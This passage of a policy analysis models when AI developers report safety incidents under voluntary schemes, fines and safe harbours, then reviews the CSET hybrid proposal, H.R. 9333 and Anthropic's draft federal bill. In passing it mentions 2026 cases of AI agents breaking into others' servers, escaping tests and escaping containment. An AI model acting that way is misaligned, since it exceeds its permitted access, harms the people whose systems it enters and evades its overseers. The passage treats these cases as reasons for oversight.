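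Applied to incident reporting, suppose a law would require 10 units of reporting at a cost to the firm of $10 million a year. A voluntary scheme costs only $0.8 million a unit, because the firm can choose the cheapest way to do it. If the law has a 40% chance of passing, refusing an agreement costs the firm $4 million on average, so it will accept up to 5 units. The regulator can expect 4 units on average by waiting for the law, so it won't accept less than that. (This assumes that the regulator cares only about the amount of reporting. In the original model it also weighs the costs.)

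| Chance of a law | Least the regulator would accept | Most the firm would accept |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 1 unit | 1.25 units |
| 40% | 4 units | 5 units |
| 80% | 8 units | 10 units |

The likelihood of legislation sets the range of possible agreements, and bargaining power determines where in that range the agreement falls. If a law is 80% likely, a regulator with strong bargaining power could get as much reporting as the law would require, at lower cost. If it is 10% likely, the two sides will still reach an agreement, but it will achieve very little, so the existence of a voluntary agreement is no evidence that it is a good one.

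For AI developers, the relevant probability is that a law passes, takes effect soon and is enforced. Congress passed CIRCIA, the cyber incident reporting law, in 2022, and its reporting requirements still don't apply. If a bill has a 60% chance of passing and then a 50% chance of taking effect within a company's planning period of a few years, the chance that it applies in that period is only 30%.

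The threat also usually applies to the whole industry, so firms can again free-ride. If five developers report enough to satisfy Congress, the sixth avoids the law even if it reports nothing. Dawson and Segerson (2008) found that some firms may still be willing to uphold an agreement while others free-ride, but they then bear all the cost. A legislature could avoid this by writing a law that applies only to firms outside the agreement.

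A legal threat works best when the bill is already drafted and legislators can tell whether firms are keeping the agreement. It works badly if public attention is likely to fade, because a company can sign while it is under pressure and do less once the pressure has passed.

### When a firm gains by reporting

A mandate changes a firm's decision about whether to report each incident. Suppose disclosing an incident would cost a firm $20 million in lawsuits and lost business, and the fine for concealing it is $1 million, the maximum for a violation of California's SB 53. A firm that conceals the incident pays nothing if nobody finds out and $21 million if somebody does. Reporting is therefore cheaper on average only if the chance of discovery is more than 20/21, or about 95%.

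If a safe harbour cuts the cost to $2 million for firms that report, the firm gains by reporting when the chance of discovery is above 2/21, or about 9.5%.

| Rule | Cost of reporting | Cost of concealment if discovered | Firm reports if the chance of discovery exceeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine, no safe harbour | $20 million | $20 million | 100% (never) |
| $1 million fine | $20 million | $21 million | 95% |
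| $1 million fine and safe harbour | $2 million | $21 million | 9.5% |
| $180 million fine | $20 million | $200 million | 10% |

A legislature that doesn't want to offer a safe harbour would need a fine of about $180 million to get roughly the same result. It could also raise the chance of discovery by protecting whistleblowers or giving inspectors access to logs.

The model leaves out the customer trust a firm may lose if it is caught hiding an incident. If losing that trust cost the firm $50 million, the $1 million fine would be enough at a 28% chance of discovery. The model also leaves out that some managers would report because they think it is right, or because they obey the law whatever the fine. On the other hand, a safe harbour as generous as the one in the table would be hard to provide, because a regulator can't waive private lawsuits. The model also assumes that the firm knows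 about the incident.

### What compulsory reporting catches and misses

Mandates seem to produce many more reports. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (Dixon and Frase, 2024), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares two systems for reporting medical errors. New York's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events in the state's hospitals between 1998 and 2003, while a national voluntary system received 176 reports from New York over a similar period.

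That 63-fold gap probably overstates the effect of compulsion, because the voluntary system covered only events that caused death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm. A comparison from road safety has a similar problem. The US road safety regulator investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. After it ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, it recorded 522 involving automated driving systems of various levels in less than two years. These counts aren't directly comparable, because the first covers investigated crashes and the second covers reported ones, and more of these cars were on the road by then.

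Compulsory systems also miss most incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department published a study of Medicare patients' medical records. State rules required hospitals to report only about 12% of the harmful events it found, and hospitals reported about 1%, or roughly one in twelve of those required.

The hospitals' internal systems had failed to detect most of the events that should have been reported, and for the most part the hospitals had not covered anything up. In 2026, some AI developers likewise took months to notice what their agents had done. A reporting law would therefore also have to require companies to keep logs and search them.

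### The case against mandates

A mandate may produce thin, defensive reports, and engineers may speak less freely than they would in a voluntary exchange. These are real drawbacks, but authorities can still learn from a thin report that something happened, and when. Investigators can then ask for the details. Dixon and Frase want an independent board to investigate major AI incidents, as the National Transportation Safety Board does for plane crashes. Without such investigative powers, a mandate could easily produce many reports but little useful information.

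Small companies are another worry. A start-up with no compliance staff could struggle to meet a 72-hour deadline, and a fine that a large lab would barely notice could ruin it. Most proposals therefore exempt small developers. The policy framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June would cover only companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. But a small company's agent can also break into someone else's server, and a voluntary channel could collect some of the cases that these exemptions miss.

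The hardest objection to answer seems to be that definitions go out of date or never become clear. In a June critique of a proposed framework for governing frontier AI, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that the term "critical safety incident" may run into the same difficulty as CIRCIA, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years after it passed. If legislators had defined AI incidents in 2023, they would probably have thought about chatbots giving dangerous answers and might have left out agents that escape from tests.

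Congress could define a few clear cases in the law and let an agency add to them. That keeps the rules current, but it also lets officials widen them, and companies will want a way to challenge the additions. A list that an agency can correct still seems better than one that only Congress can change.

### CSET's three channels

Dixon and Frase propose combining three kinds of reporting to address both under-reporting and narrow definitions. Companies would have to report "covered incidents" to an outside body, usually a government agency, and could report anything else voluntarily. Members of the public, journalists and watchdogs would have their own channel.

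The paper leaves later work to define "covered incidents" by type of harm, scale and who was involved. It also doesn't specify whether reporting near misses should be compulsory or voluntary, and its general description of an AI incident requires some harm to have occurred. The natural way to apply the design is to require reporting of serious incidents and keep it voluntary for most near misses, much as aviation does. After the events of 2026, there is a strong case for requiring reporting of the worst near misses too.

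A central authority would set the minimum information that every report must contain, and agencies for health, transport and other sectors could add their own questions. Dixon and Frase think a shared minimum is necessary because US states adopted different lists of reportable medical errors, which made national figures very hard to compile. They also suggest that AI systems record data automatically, as flight recorders do, and think a voluntary option may make companies less hostile to compulsory reporting.

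Besides filling gaps, the public channel could lead firms to report more incidents themselves. In the example above, a firm with a safe harbour reports if the chance of discovery is above 9.5%. If reports from victims and journalists raised that chance from 5% to 15%, the firm would start to report incidents it used to hide. The effect would be weakest for failures inside a lab.

### H.R. 9333

A bill before Congress relies on voluntary reporting alone. Representatives Ross, Hurd and Beyer introduced H.R. 9333, the *AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* (2026), on 18 June. Ross then offered a replacement, the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9333* (2026). The replacement would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) agree on common definitions with companies, researchers and civil society groups, and set up a national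 database of AI flaws.

The bill defines a flaw broadly, as conditions or behaviour that let an AI system violate a safety or security policy, even if nobody meant harm and none resulted. That would include many near misses. For incidents, the bill would only have NIST bring people together to consider a voluntary tracking process, and assess whether the effort was useful and worth the cost. NIST would report to Congress within three years of the bill becoming law.

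The text contains no duty to report, no penalty and no safe harbour. It leaves a firm in the top row of the table, where disclosing a $20 million incident is never in its interest. The database could still attract reports that cost little to make, such as flaws that outside researchers find. Its definitions might be the most valuable part, because a later mandate would need them, but three years is a long time to wait.

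A week later, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), or H.R. 9477, proposed a compulsory alternative. PYMNTS's *House Republican Introduces Bill Requiring AI Firms to Report Serious Safety Incidents* (2026) apparently describes the same bill, saying it would require advanced AI developers to report serious safety failures and cybersecurity breaches to the federal government.

### Anthropic's draft bill

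Anthropic has been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published it on 16 October. Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, says it translates the June framework into legislative language (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

Under the framework, developers would have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, starting when they discovered it or had facts that gave them good reason to believe it had happened. A company therefore could not delay reporting by leaving its investigation unfinished. The public could not use records laws to obtain the reports. Complying would give a company no immunity from state liability claims, so disclosure would remain costly.

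The framework instead relies on larger fines for failing to report, which would grow with repeated violations and with a company's worldwide revenue. The framework doesn't specify a percentage, but a 1% fine on a company with revenue of $20 billion would be $200 million. In the earlier example, a fine of that size would make reporting worthwhile for the firm if the chance of discovery was above about 9%, even without a safe harbour.

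These penalties would apply to few of the 2026 incidents. The framework's definition of an incident is close to California's, so it probably wouldn't cover another break-in like the one at Hugging Face.

Stanciuc reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) that the leaked draft would also override some state laws, including those on incident reporting. New York and Illinois are about to require reports within 72 hours. If the bill kept the framework's 15-day deadline, it would replace theirs with a longer one. Cimino argues that common national standards make sense for incident reporting, but said that Anthropic would revise the language on state laws.

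Critics compare the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill from July that would also override state laws on frontier AI. The LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace* notes that the FRONTIER Act sets a 72-hour deadline and that three of its four definitions of a critical safety incident require no harm. Its reporting rules therefore look stronger than those in Anthropic's framework.

Anthropic's draft adds another source of reports. Independent evaluators would examine the labs' models and have 72 hours to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department. That could make failures inside a lab more likely to be discovered. However, labs could pay their evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result, and evaluators could certify themselves. Labs might therefore choose the least demanding evaluators. The June framework had warned about this and suggested licensing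 evaluators, rating them and assigning the best ones to labs at random.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the draft bill has better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on models that escape containment. His main objections are that evaluators would need no licence and that the government would find it very hard to block a dangerous model. He adds that the Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because the bill would override state laws, only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Developers would also no longer face the threat of stricter state laws, so they would have less reason to offer more in voluntary agreements than federal law required.
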